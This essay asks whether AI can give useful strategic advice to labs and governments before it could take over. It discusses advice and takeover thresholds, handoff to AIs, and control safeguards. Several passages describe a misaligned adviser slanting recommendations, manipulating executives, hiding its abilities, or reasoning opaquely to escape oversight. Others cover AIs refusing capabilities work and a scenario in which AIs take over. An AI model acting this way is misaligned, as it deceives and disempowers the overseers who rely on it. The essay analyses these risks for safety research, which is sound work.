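# Can AI give useful strategic advice before it is capable of taking over?

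## The question and the terms it uses

The people who build and regulate AI must decide whether to train a more powerful model, how much safety work to finish first, and whether to offer a rival a deal to slow down. They make these decisions under great uncertainty and may wait years to learn whether they chose well. AI systems with good judgement could help them by supplying forecasts, warnings, plans and draft agreements. But an AI that is good at this could also outplan the people it advises if its aims differed from theirs. It therefore matters a lot whether AI that gives really useful strategic advice arrives before AI that could take power from humanity, and how much time lies between the two.

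Suppose a laboratory asks its best model whether to train a stronger one. To answer well, the model must forecast what the successor could do, judge which safeguards would hold against it, and have some idea of how competitors would react to a delay. It must also present its view in a form that busy executives will act on. A model whose goals differ from its developers' could use the same abilities to write a well-argued recommendation that serves its own goals instead. It could predict which safeguards will fail, use its understanding of competitors to make a delay look ruinous, and use its understanding of the executives to win their approval.

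This is close to current practice. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company raised unresolved safety questions about AI systems that help build more powerful successors.

### Wei Dai's proposal

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, wrote that people are much worse at strategic thinking than at inventing technology. AIs may turn out the same way, so improving their strategic competence might matter a great deal. He added that this is "even more of a double-edged blade" than improving their competence at philosophy, his main concern until then. A hostile system could use better planning directly against its overseers, but could do little to them with a better grasp of ethics. Dai thought it more robustly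 good to improve human strategic thinking, but saw no obvious way to do that either.

In February 2026 Dai developed this idea into a proposal, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Dai suggests that sufficiently competent AIs may realise that this process is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), philosophy or strategy. They might then convince people of the danger and help them arrange a pause. He offers this as a path for someone who is fairly confident that AIs of roughly human ability are aligned but worries about what follows them. He warns that if those AIs are not aligned, the effort could backfire, because being better at strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

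Why strategy rather than philosophy? Both give a learner little or no feedback from reality, and both leave people to judge the answers. Dai thinks strategy may still be a good deal easier to improve, because people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for and because high-level strategy continues from low- and mid-level strategy, which developers can train more easily. (Whether they could train it ahead of the dangerous abilities is a further question.)

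He also distinguishes his proposal, in which AIs argue for a pause but leave the choice to people, from an older one in which AIs refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. He sees two problems with refusal. The AIs may lack the strategic competence to decide to refuse, and many human researchers have not refused either. Refusal also goes against what the company wants, so the company could probably train it away.

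One reader of the post replied that plenty of strategically competent people already think it a bad idea to build superintelligence now, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. On this view, AIs would change the situation mainly by having more influence, and in most futures where they successfully refuse to build superintelligence, they succeed only because they have taken over. Dai need not accept this bleak forecast, since an AI adviser might find agreements that people have missed. But the reply does show that sound advice from an AI doesn't help if it repeats what well-informed people already believe and nobody changes course.

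### Competence, misalignment and scheming

Strategic competence is skill at choosing high-level courses of action under uncertainty, where other actors respond and feedback is scarce. A chess program faces an opponent but gets the result of every game, while a government that signs a treaty on AI may not know for a decade whether it was wise. Strategic advice means the forecasts, warnings, plans and proposed agreements that an AI with this skill can give to people, who use them to decide and act.

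A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend, whether or not it does so openly. It is scheming if it deliberately hides those aims, for instance by behaving well only while people are testing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the broader term "strategic deception" for cases where a model induces false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and notes that a model can deceive people about its alignment or its capabilities. An adviser that hides its aims could slant its recommendations, and one that hides its ability could give mediocre advice and lead people to conclude that AI is not yet much use for strategy.

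Takeover-relevant competence is the mix of abilities that would give a misaligned AI a real chance of disempowering humanity under the safeguards in place. Strategic competence is part of the mix, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination or level of abilities a loss of control would require. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on "strategically superhuman agents", emphasizes the skills of chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting and persuading people and groups, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. It predicts no existential risk from AI before agents reach human level in these skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a more technical list, which includes planning and persuasion but also evading oversight, seizing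 money and computing power, cyber attacks and AI research.

The Singapore document says that evidence for all the abilities on its list is growing but that current capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control. It takes that judgement from the international report published in February 2026, so the judgement does not cover models released since.

Abilities also matter little if an agent lacks the resources to use them. A commenter on the essay about strategically superhuman agents imagined a small, misaligned agent on a laptop with hardly any money, and doubted that its existence would mean humanity had lost. The author agreed, replying that an agent is strategically superhuman in the essay's sense only if it has the resources to act on its plans at a level that rivals the most capable groups of people.

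### Advice and handoff

A laboratory's leaders take advice from an AI when they read its recommendation, question it and then choose. In a handoff, they let AIs make most strategic and research decisions without waiting for people to check them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full handoff, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. It also describes partial handoffs. For example, if the AIs are trustworthy on everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later AIs can handle them.

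An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions over to AIs on the grounds that they are likely to be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and faster in a period when hard decisions come quickly. This is a different claim from saying that AIs can advise well, and it requires far more trust in them. The word "adviser" does not always mark the difference. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists "deference to credible AI advisors" among the arguments a developer might give for the safety of much more powerful systems, and deferring to an adviser is close to handing it the decision.

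In practice, there is no sharp line between advising and controlling. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, compares the situation to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war. A commenter on the draft proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by an AI. At the extreme, people could rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they no longer direct what happens, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "passive" loss of control. A takeover is the active kind, and people could avoid one but still lose control passively through the advice they ask for.

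The draft also distinguishes handing off decisions from handing off trust. People have handed off trust once the AIs could take over if they chose to. In *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, this happens around September 2027. An AI called Agent-4 regularly advises the leaders of a fictional laboratory on strategy, and the laboratory has also asked it to design and align its own successor. In one of the two endings the AIs later take over, but for at least several months human executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders, and the AIs obey. So the fact that people are still formally in charge, taking advice and making decisions, is poor evidence that the adviser could not seize power.

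### Two thresholds and a window

The advice threshold is the capability level at which AI advice would greatly improve how people handle AI risk. The takeover threshold is the level at which a takeover attempt would have a non-trivial chance of success against existing safeguards. If AI reaches the advice threshold first, the window is the time from then until it reaches the takeover threshold.

This picture adapts an idea from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes in his own name. In the fourth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he describes a "sweet spot" in AI development that meets two conditions. First, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to apply those capabilities. Second, given the countermeasures people have taken, these AIs have no way to disempower humanity with a non-trivial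 chance of success.

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of such AIs, but several of his other examples are strategic advice in the sense used here: forecasting risks, helping decision-makers choose more wisely by their own lights, finding deals that benefit both sides, and designing ways to make commitments credible. He notes that different uses may have different sweet spots, so AIs might be able to help with coordination at a lower capability level than they need for alignment research. The same is presumably true of different kinds of advice. An AI that can spot a hole in a laboratory's deployment plan may be far from able to draft a treaty that the United States and China would both sign. "The advice threshold" is therefore shorthand for a capability level that depends on what the advice is for.

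The takeover threshold depends on the AI's circumstances as well as its abilities. A model that works under close monitoring, with no access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up), may have no route to power, while the same model in control of the laboratory's security system may have several. A laboratory can therefore raise the threshold without changing the model, by improving security and monitoring, or lower it by granting more access. Carlsmith points out that AI labour can help strengthen these countermeasures. He also calls the sweet spot much scarier than earlier stages of development, since the countermeasures may be the only reason the AIs in it can't take over.

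The length of the window follows from these quantities:

**window = (takeover threshold − advice threshold) ÷ rate of progress + time bought by slowing down**

An example shows how the window between the advice threshold and the takeover threshold can change. The numbers are invented, and the actual rate of progress would have to be measured. If the advice threshold is 100 on some index of capability, the takeover threshold is 110, and AI gains 20 points a year, the window lasts six months. Safeguards that raise the takeover threshold to 115 lengthen it to nine months. If progress is twice as fast, the original six months shrink to three. A four-month pause in progress between the thresholds adds four months.

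The takeover threshold can also move during the window. If better safeguards raise it by 10 points a year while AI capability rises by 20, the gap closes at 10 points a year and the window lasts twelve months instead of six. If the threshold rises as fast as capability, the window stays open. Carlsmith hopes for the same thing, which he describes with two feedback loops. In one, capable AIs speed up the development of more capable AIs. In the other, safe use of capable AIs improves safety, which makes it possible to use still more capable ones. He wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop. The threshold can also fall if a laboratory under competitive pressure gives its AIs more freedom than its safeguards can cover.

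If the gap between the thresholds is zero, AI becomes a really useful adviser just as it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith calls this a "no sweet spot view". If the gap is negative, AI can take over before its advice is much good, a possibility he mentions in a footnote. People could still ask AI for advice in either case, but it would be able to disempower them and they would have to rely on it choosing not to, so alignment would have to come before the advice.

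The formula's last term only works when the gap is positive. If laboratories pause after AI has passed both thresholds, a takeover is already possible at the level where they stop. The pause gives them time, which may be valuable, but it doesn't create a window. To open one, they would have to raise the takeover threshold above the level of their current systems, or go back to weaker systems and find a way to get useful advice from those.

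The timing of a slowdown therefore matters. If people can only restrain AI development for a limited time in total, Carlsmith sees a case for spending that time in the sweet spot, where AIs can use it. He is not sure the total is limited, because practising restraint early might make it easier later. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the brink and then slow down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith adds that even if AIs do most or all of the alignment work, the amount of time they have for it still matters.

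### The trouble with a single scale

The formula subtracts one capability level from another, which assumes that capability is a single quantity. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted a one-dimensional scale as "a reasonable conceit for a toy model", so long as readers remember that it is one. He was more critical of the idea that there is a capability level up to which an actor can safely go. He wrote that safety depends on much besides capability, and that what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right may be very different from what it could safely deploy given its actual organisational ability. He also asked which actor's level was meant, since humanity's survival depends on every actor.

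Carlsmith replied that he had named many of these complications in an earlier essay, including the many dimensions of capability and the presence of several actors. He had tried more complicated schemes and preferred the simple one. That seems a fair defence of a sketch of the whole safety problem, but the simplification matters more when the question is which of two abilities arrives first, because AI systems' abilities are uneven. *The Problem* predicts that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives unevenness as a reason to expect no clear time gap between AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and the deployment of powerful agents at scale.

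Two systems with the same average score could reach the thresholds for takeover and useful strategic advice in different orders. One that is excellent at writing and breaking software but misjudges people and institutions might become capable of takeover while its strategic advice is still poor. Another, with sound political judgement and middling technical skill, might advise well for some time before it could threaten anyone. The order therefore depends on the capability profile, or how strong a system is at each kind of task, and developers have some influence over that profile. Better strategic judgement brings a system closer to both thresholds, whereas better hacking mostly brings it closer to the takeover threshold.

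Wentworth's question about whose level is meant also applies to the window. Each laboratory has its own models and safeguards, so each has its own takeover threshold. A careful laboratory may still be getting good advice from a model it can contain when a less careful laboratory trains a model it can't contain.

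## The view that useful advice comes first

On the optimistic view, the advice threshold lies well below the takeover threshold, so for some time people will get good advice from AIs that could not seize power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended an early version in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky probably underestimates how useful AI will become before it is catastrophically dangerous. Carlsmith and researchers at Forethought have since described what the useful systems might do. None of them thinks a good outcome is assured. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear that people will benefit from a sweet spot at all.

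### Helping people and defeating them

An AI adviser adds to human judgement, so it is useful once it helps people make better choices than they would have made alone, even if it knows less than they do about almost everything. An official with two days to comment on a draft treaty would benefit from an AI that notices two contradictory clauses, even if it could never have written the treaty. Taking over requires more, because the AI would have to overcome that official, her colleagues, the security services and any other AIs they use.

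An AI adviser also has a low standard to beat. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) observes that people who want to know how a situation will develop mostly rely on intuition and pundits. A forecasting system could therefore help even if it were mediocre by the standards of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), provided it fits smoothly into people's work. Christiano expects AIs to transform the world while they are still worse than people in many important ways, because they are so fast and cheap. For example, a laboratory could have a model read its deployment plan a thousand times, far more than any employee would, and look for a different flaw each time.

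Errors also cost an adviser less. Suppose an AI gets things right four times in five. If it reviews five separate plans, it gives four good reviews on average, and people may catch the bad one. If it attempts a takeover that needs five steps in a row to succeed, its chance is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, and a failure may show its overseers what it was trying to do. (The numbers are invented, and real steps would not be independent.)

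Finally, people can provide the resources an adviser lacks. A president who accepts a recommendation can use public money, the civil service and the law to carry it out, whereas an AI plotting a takeover would have to obtain money, computing power and cooperation in secret. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. He was writing about a company using its AI, but an AI acting alone would face the same governments without the company's legal standing.

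This is a good argument, but it proves less than it may seem to. How much error people can tolerate depends on the kind of advice. A model that reviews plans can be wrong one time in five without much harm, but a model that wrongly tells a laboratory to train a dangerous successor may do serious harm with a single error. Tolerating errors also requires that people can often recognise bad advice. And a misaligned adviser can gain the use of people's authority by persuading them to act on its behalf. Carlsmith mentions a milder problem, "harmful delegation", in which even AIs that behave broadly as intended can weaken people's understanding and control if people rely on them too much. So the adviser's advantage over the attacker shrinks as people stop questioning the advice they get.

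Advice can be useful without reaching the advice threshold, which requires it to greatly improve how people handle AI risk. Spotting a contradictory clause falls far short of that. The optimist needs some reason to think that such modest help can add up to an improvement that large.

### Many modest improvements

Yudkowsky has argued that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single action that drastically improves the situation, for instance by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His best-known example is melting all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. An AI that could do this could also do a great deal else, so if safety depended on such an act, the first AI capable enough to help would also be capable, or nearly capable, of taking over.

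Christiano considers the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He writes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for AI to greatly reduce the risk. He says aligned AIs can help by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by using up the "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Carlsmith calls this "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which a very large number of people and AIs each contribute and no single contribution has to be dramatic.

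Christiano also dislikes the politics of pivotal acts. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory acquires overwhelming hard power and then uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks traditional policy influence is more likely to work, though he concedes that success would be historically unusual. An AI adviser can help with this approach without having any power of its own, because policy influence works through evidence and argument.

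Christiano also expects AIs that generate ideas, recognise problems in them and propose changes to be of some use well before AIs can double the pace of AI research. Events so far seem consistent with that order, if OpenAI is right that it now has an automated research intern. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He therefore rejects the claim that recursive self-improvement must quickly become lethal, but he does not claim that alignment research will succeed in time.

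His reasons also fit technical help better than strategic advice. He thinks AIs are more likely to become superhuman at research than at manipulating people, if developers want that, because developers will train them mainly on research, give them tools for it and have many of them collaborate on it. That is reassuring if the AI's job is to find holes in a monitoring system, but less so if it is to advise on talks with a rival power, because advising on negotiation takes much the same understanding of people as manipulating them.

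*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepts part of his complaint and prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection takes. But it argues that such a system still needs aligned AI capable enough to run it. If that is right, modest improvements may never add up to protection against a much stronger unaligned AI. A defender of the advice-first view can reply that advice only has to help people avoid building that AI. This reply seems sound to me only if laboratories and governments change course, and Christiano is not confident that they would. In 2019 he thought humanity was as likely as not to rise to a challenge this large and new, and COVID lowered his confidence.

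### What AIs could advise on

Carlsmith doesn't rank the advisory uses on his list by difficulty, but his remarks and Forethought's suggest a rough order. Forecasting probably needs the least capability. As Carlsmith notes, it gives concrete, quantitative feedback, which developers can use to train an AI and to judge how well it does. Forethought describes current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but adds that language models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to notice when a question is unlike anything they have seen. This is a serious weakness, because some of the most important questions are of this kind, with few past cases to go on. A good record of forecasting next quarter's elections is only weak evidence that a model can forecast what happens after AI begins to automate AI research.

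Much of risk evaluation is also within reach. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could design and run tests of dangerous abilities, help write and assess safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and help create "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. A lot of this is technical work whose results people can test. For example, if an AI reports that a monitor misses a certain attack, the laboratory can try the attack.

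Promoting individual caution comes next, which means helping a laboratory or an official foresee the consequences of going ahead. Finding an objection is generally easier than making a plan, because one sound objection can be enough to defeat a plan. Developers can also train AIs to find objections. Christiano suggests searching for AIs that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Weighing the objections against the downsides of delay takes broader judgement, and feedback on that judgement is scarce.

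Negotiation tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the easiest are largely reading. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a discussion of a project at Harvard's Belfer Center on using AI in diplomacy. One panellist, Gabriela Ramos, described UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for which negotiators had to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries. A model can help with that without much strategic judgement. Finding a deal that both sides prefer to no deal takes far more judgement, because the model has to work out what each side would give up, even if that side is hiding it.

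Designing credible agreements looks hardest. Carlsmith's examples include monitoring built into chips and inspections that protect privacy. A rival who wants to cheat will look for a flaw in such a scheme, so a design that works most of the time isn't good enough. The work also requires skill in computer security, which would help an AI escape control. This is a problem for Wei Dai's hope that AIs will help people arrange a pause, which is much harder than warning them of the danger.

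*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the management journal *Strategy Science*, similarly predicts that AI will enter companies' strategy work where people can best measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If laboratories and governments follow the same pattern, they will get AI forecasts well before they get AI advice on the decisions that matter most.

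### Bringing the tools forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that people can change the order in which AI abilities arrive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want more work on three groups of applications. Epistemic tools include forecasting and fact-checking systems. Coordination tools would help parties negotiate, verify treaties and monitor dangerous technology without exposing everything else to surveillance. The third group targets particular risks, for example by automating alignment research or improving information security, and most of it is not strategic advice.

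The later *Design sketches* describe three tools for "strategic awareness" in more detail:

- **Ambient superforecasting.** A user asks a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, looks up comparable past cases and other evidence, estimates probabilities and explains how its answer might differ from what the user had in mind.
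- **Scenario planning on tap.** A user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system identifies the main actors, plays out their decisions in hundreds of simulations and reports which factors changed the outcome. A "game master" model decides what effect each move has.
- **Automated OSINT.** The name stands for open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of public information. A user selects a reported statement or action and gets an account of the likely incentives behind it.

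Forethought thinks basic versions of the first two are already feasible. It is less sure how to make scenario planning work very well, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows. Developers can test the system on historical cases, but a coherent story may still be wrong about how events work. The OSINT tool is limited when relevant information is private, which is often the case when people would most want to use the tool.

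Forethought thinks people could speed these tools up because the market, though it will eventually build most valuable applications, leaves gaps and takes time. Developers could collect the data that a tool needs, such as a set of known errors in decision-making, and build benchmarks for tasks like negotiation. They could write scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task, so that the tool works as soon as a capable enough model appears. Laboratories could reserve computing power for these tools. Others could work on the interface or on getting institutions ready, since a government that takes a year to approve a tool can't use it during that year, however capable the model is.

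Commercially attractive applications may arrive only weeks or months sooner, while Forethought thinks neglected ones could arrive many months or even years sooner. Even a small speedup can change which of two abilities comes first. Suppose AI improves by 20 points a year on some index, takeover becomes possible at 110, and a good negotiation tool would arrive at 115, three months later. If developers get the tool working six months sooner, it arrives at 105, three months before takeover becomes possible.

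Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the limits of this plan. Companies may cut their own investment when others fund a tool, and later models may make the work trivial to reproduce or unnecessary, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The authors answer that a short-lived gain can be worth having if it comes at a crucial time. They expect negotiation tools to do very little to speed up AI in general, because these tools are peripheral to AI research. They expect a larger effect from automating research in one field, which could spill over into others.

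The plan has a clear practical advantage over slowing dangerous work. Anyone can build a useful tool without permission, but if one company agrees not to build something risky, another can build it instead. Nobody has measured how much time people could gain, so I would not rely much on the exact estimates, but the advice threshold does depend partly on what people choose to build.

### Tools for groups or autonomous strategists

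When Dai called AI strategic competence a double-edged blade, one reader replied that developers could reduce the danger by deliberately building tools that improve the strategic competence of people and groups. The reader admitted that the difference between the two sounds subtle but thought it would lead to quite different work. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* explains that the work would differ because people tend to ask what they can usefully get an AI to do for them, and so overlook most possible designs, of which AI agents are "only a very narrow slice". The essay also counts the reasoning of teams and whole societies as human reasoning.

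An autonomous strategist receives a goal, makes a plan and perhaps carries it out. A tool for a group might instead show cabinet members where their forecasts differ, or record which departments are usually overconfident. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries for sensitive information. Two laboratories could each tell such a system the terms on which they would slow down, and learn only whether the terms are compatible. The system wouldn't need to pursue its own goals for months or act outside the conversation.

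Carlsmith's framework gives a reason to expect this to be safer. One way for AIs to lack the means to disempower humanity is not to be agents in the relevant sense. If strategic tools stayed non-agentic, developers could improve them a great deal without bringing those particular systems closer to a takeover.

They probably would not stay that way. The scenario-planning tool already predicts how other actors will respond, compares possible actions and looks for places where a small change could greatly affect the outcome. To turn it into an autonomous strategist, a developer would add a goal, a loop that keeps choosing the most promising action, and permission to send messages and spend money. This would not be hard for a laboratory that already runs AI agents. Researchers are already working on the agentic version. *Beyond Black Boxes*, written for the same special issue of *Strategy Science*,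 maps the design choices for agentic AI systems that do strategy.

How far useful strategic advice can be separated from the ability to take over depends on where the strategic skill is. If developers train it into a model's weights, every agent built on that model has it. If it is mostly in the scaffolding, the software around the model, a misaligned agent needs access to that software or the ability to write its own, and people can at least inspect the steps. Forethought favours scaffolded agents over agents trained end to end partly because they are more transparent. Some of the benefits of advice are outside the software, such as officials who have rehearsed a crisis or a treaty with inspectors already at work. An AI can't acquire these by running the software, though it can plan around them.

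The tools also differ in whom they help. An inspection system that two governments trust helps them act together against a dangerous AI but is of little use to the AI. A tool that predicts which argument will persuade a particular minister helps an honest adviser and a manipulator about equally. Developers who want the benefits of the proposal should therefore favour tools for verification and trusted exchange over tools that model persuasion. However, reliable verification seems to be among the uses that need the most capability.

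People can misuse even a tool that never becomes an agent. Forethought warns that better foresight could help people scheme at others' expense, and that those who can afford the most computing power might outmanoeuvre everyone else. Coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, and commitment tools could make threats more credible. *Defense-favoured coordination tech* calls it "somewhat fraught" to speed up coordination technology in general, and recommends choosing projects carefully. For strategic-awareness tools, Forethought's main safeguard is broad distribution, so that no small group has all the foresight. But sharing the components more widely also lets more people assemble them into an agent.

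## The view that judgement can be trained ahead of dangerous abilities

Forethought wants to build useful tools around whatever models the laboratories produce, while Ryan Greenblatt proposes changing the models themselves. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how people can safely use AIs that may be misaligned. He argues that developers can train good judgement ahead of other abilities, so that AIs become fit for the hardest safety work while their general capability is still fairly low. At that level they are less likely to scheme, and easier to catch if they do. If he is right, developers have some control over whether AIs can give useful strategic advice before they can take over.

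His subject is handing decisions over to AIs rather than taking advice from them. He expects competitive laboratories to find it harder and harder to avoid relying on AIs for decisions, and he wants those AIs to be good enough to make them. He thinks a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be far better. But an AI that can manage a laboratory's response to AI risk can presumably also advise on it, so much of his argument applies to advice too.

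### The abilities he wants first

Greenblatt mainly wants AIs to get better at conceptual reasoning, which is work on open-ended questions whose answers nobody can quickly confirm by experiment or proof. One such question is what a laboratory's overall plan for AI risk should be. He wants AIs that can do research in confused fields, foresee safety problems and make sound strategic choices where feedback is poor. He also wants them to have "wisdom", roughly the ability to form accurate beliefs even when evidence to correct them is rare.

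Greenblatt suggests the best human experts as a reasonable standard for AI judgement. He mostly rejects the common objection that good judgement about AI safety must be extremely hard to achieve because the experts disagree wildly. He names four researchers who disagree a great deal (Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares) and thinks AIs that formed beliefs as well as any of them would probably be good enough. Errors of judgement might make the work go five times slower, but he thinks evidence will settle many of the disputes and AIs will have enough labour to pursue several approaches at once. This answer works better for research than for strategy, because a laboratory can test two theories of deception in parallel but has to choose whether to train a dangerous successor.

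To train these skills, developers need tasks that exercise them and that someone can score. Forecasting is the obvious one. Greenblatt also mentions games that call for decisions under deep uncertainty and some kinds of research taste, meaning the sense of which experiment is worth running. Where good tasks are lacking, he would have people supply examples and grade answers, even if that means hiring experts at the last minute. He would also test which kinds of training happen to improve judgement elsewhere, then do much more of those. Wei Dai also hopes that developers can train strategic skill deliberately, though he wants AIs to use it to persuade people to pause.

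Some of the work would be elicitation, which means getting a system to apply abilities it already has to a given task. A model might know enough to find the flaw in a safety plan but never look for it, because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Greenblatt is wary of improving elicitation in general, since that would also make AIs more useful for building more powerful AIs. He prefers to work on narrower skills such as philosophy and wisdom. Companies have little commercial reason to focus on these, so he thinks the mix of abilities AIs have by default could be a lot worse than the best one available.

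The plan is somewhat circular, because deciding which abilities to raise, and how far, requires the kind of judgement that the AIs don't have yet. Greenblatt would therefore leave these decisions to people until AIs are better at them.

### Why bring them forward

Greenblatt gives three reasons. The first is that AI might otherwise take over before it could do all the safety work. He thinks this is unlikely but not impossible, because a takeover may not require every ability that safety work does. An AI might be able to seize and defend a data centre without knowing how to align its successor. It would then face the same problem that people face now. Greenblatt suggests in a footnote that the AI might pause and use human labour to solve the problem.

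His second reason concerns opaque reasoning, which happens inside a network and leaves no text that people can read. An AI that is good at this can plan a deception without writing it down. If poor judgement is all that keeps AIs from doing safety work, developers could wait for more generally capable models, but those will probably be better at opaque reasoning too. Training judgement directly lets developers rely on a model that is less able to hide its aims.

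The third reason is that if AIs can start the work earlier, they have more time before a reckless competitor or some other danger arrives. They also work faster once poor judgement stops holding them back.

The first and third reasons would also support building better tools around existing models. Only the second reason depends on changing what the models are good at, and it assumes that weaker models are less dangerous.

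### Relying on the weakest AIs that can do the work

Greenblatt mostly assumes that people deal with scheming separately, and that the first AIs they rely on are not schemers. He assumes the same about other problems that would make tests of an AI's behaviour misleading, such as an enemy tampering with its training data. These assumptions set aside much of the risk. For a developer on the present course, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack alignment, wisdom or competence in less sinister ways than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. Better judgement therefore addresses the larger part of the risk only for careless developers, who are less likely to train for it.

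Greenblatt would rely on AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably on none that are qualitatively smarter than the best human experts. He expects AIs at that level to be less likely to scheme. People can also oversee them more easily, which makes it easier to train them to do what people want on tasks that nobody can check. If the laboratory has trusted a schemer by mistake, it has a better chance of recovering when the schemer is weaker, though Greenblatt doesn't place much hope in that.

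He has another reason, which is less flattering to AI companies. A company that trains an AI it can't contain may discover that the AI is scheming and deploy it anyway. He also suspects that companies are biased in how they see the risks, because handing decisions to AIs sounds frightening while training a more powerful model sounds like ordinary business. They may therefore keep making models more capable and put off the work that would make a handoff safe.

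Smarter AIs might finish the work only slightly sooner. Greenblatt thinks AIs at the level of top experts might already run more than thirty times as fast as people, and that human preparation will take longer than anything the AIs do afterwards. Suppose people need three months to prepare, and the AIs then have a year's worth of work to do. At 20 times human speed they would finish in 18 days, and at 500 times in less than a day, a small difference compared with the three months of preparation. With five years' worth of work, the slower AIs would also need three months, and speed would matter more. Even then, Greenblatt notes, the first AIs could decide for themselves whether to build faster ones, after thinking about it for longer than people could.

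A deeper worry is that no AI will be good enough at strategy while it is still too weak to take over. People learn from far fewer examples than current training methods require. Strategy offers few examples, so an AI may need to learn as efficiently as the best human experts to be any good at it. But an AI that learned so efficiently could also train on much more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at most things. Greenblatt guesses that safety work doesn't require such efficient learning, since AIs can make up for slow learning with more data and other strengths. He isn't confident, and says the possibility that it does makes relying on AIs look substantially less attractive.

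### Min-H and Max-C

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen state these ideas more precisely in an alignment roadmap written to accompany AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Much of the roadmap deals with a less fortunate world, in which a responsible company must make the best of a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. The roadmap is labelled a "very rough draft", to be treated as internal research notes, and its two thresholds are working ideas that nobody has measured.

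Min-H, for "minimum handoff", is the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff is viable. The definition assumes that developers have aligned the AIs well enough and improved whatever narrow skills the handoff needs. A model can reach Min-H before they have done this, so being at Min-H doesn't mean the model is safe to rely on. An AI at Min-H has at least the general capability to automate both AI research and technical safety work.

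Max-C, short for "maximum controllable", is the highest capability at which safeguards still work. Beyond it, either AIs can defeat the safeguards or the safeguards restrict them so much that they do little useful work.

These levels resemble the advice and takeover thresholds but are not the same. Min-H is probably well above the advice threshold for most kinds of advice, since an AI might give excellent advice about a treaty long before it could automate AI research. Max-C is closer to the takeover threshold, but it also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are.

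Min-H is a measure of general capability, so it depends on which skills AIs are relatively good or bad at. If safety work needs good conceptual reasoning and AIs are bad at it, developers must keep raising general capability until even this weak skill is good enough. By then the AIs may be extremely powerful in other ways. Larsen is 80% confident that AIs at Min-H would multiply the pace of AI research by between 5 and 100, and he calls even that range pretty uncertain.

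Suppose a handoff needs judgement of 100 on some scale, and a model's judgement is always 20 points behind its general capability. Min-H is then 120. If special training narrows the gap to 8 points, Min-H falls to 108. With Max-C at 110, the training has moved the handoff from a level where safeguards fail to one where they hold. (The scale and the numbers are invented.)

Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H, but they aren't sure. If it does, the leading company can train up to Min-H under effective safeguards and pause there. It can then use most of its lead to make the AIs trustworthy and improve their judgement, leaving some time for the AIs to use after the handoff.

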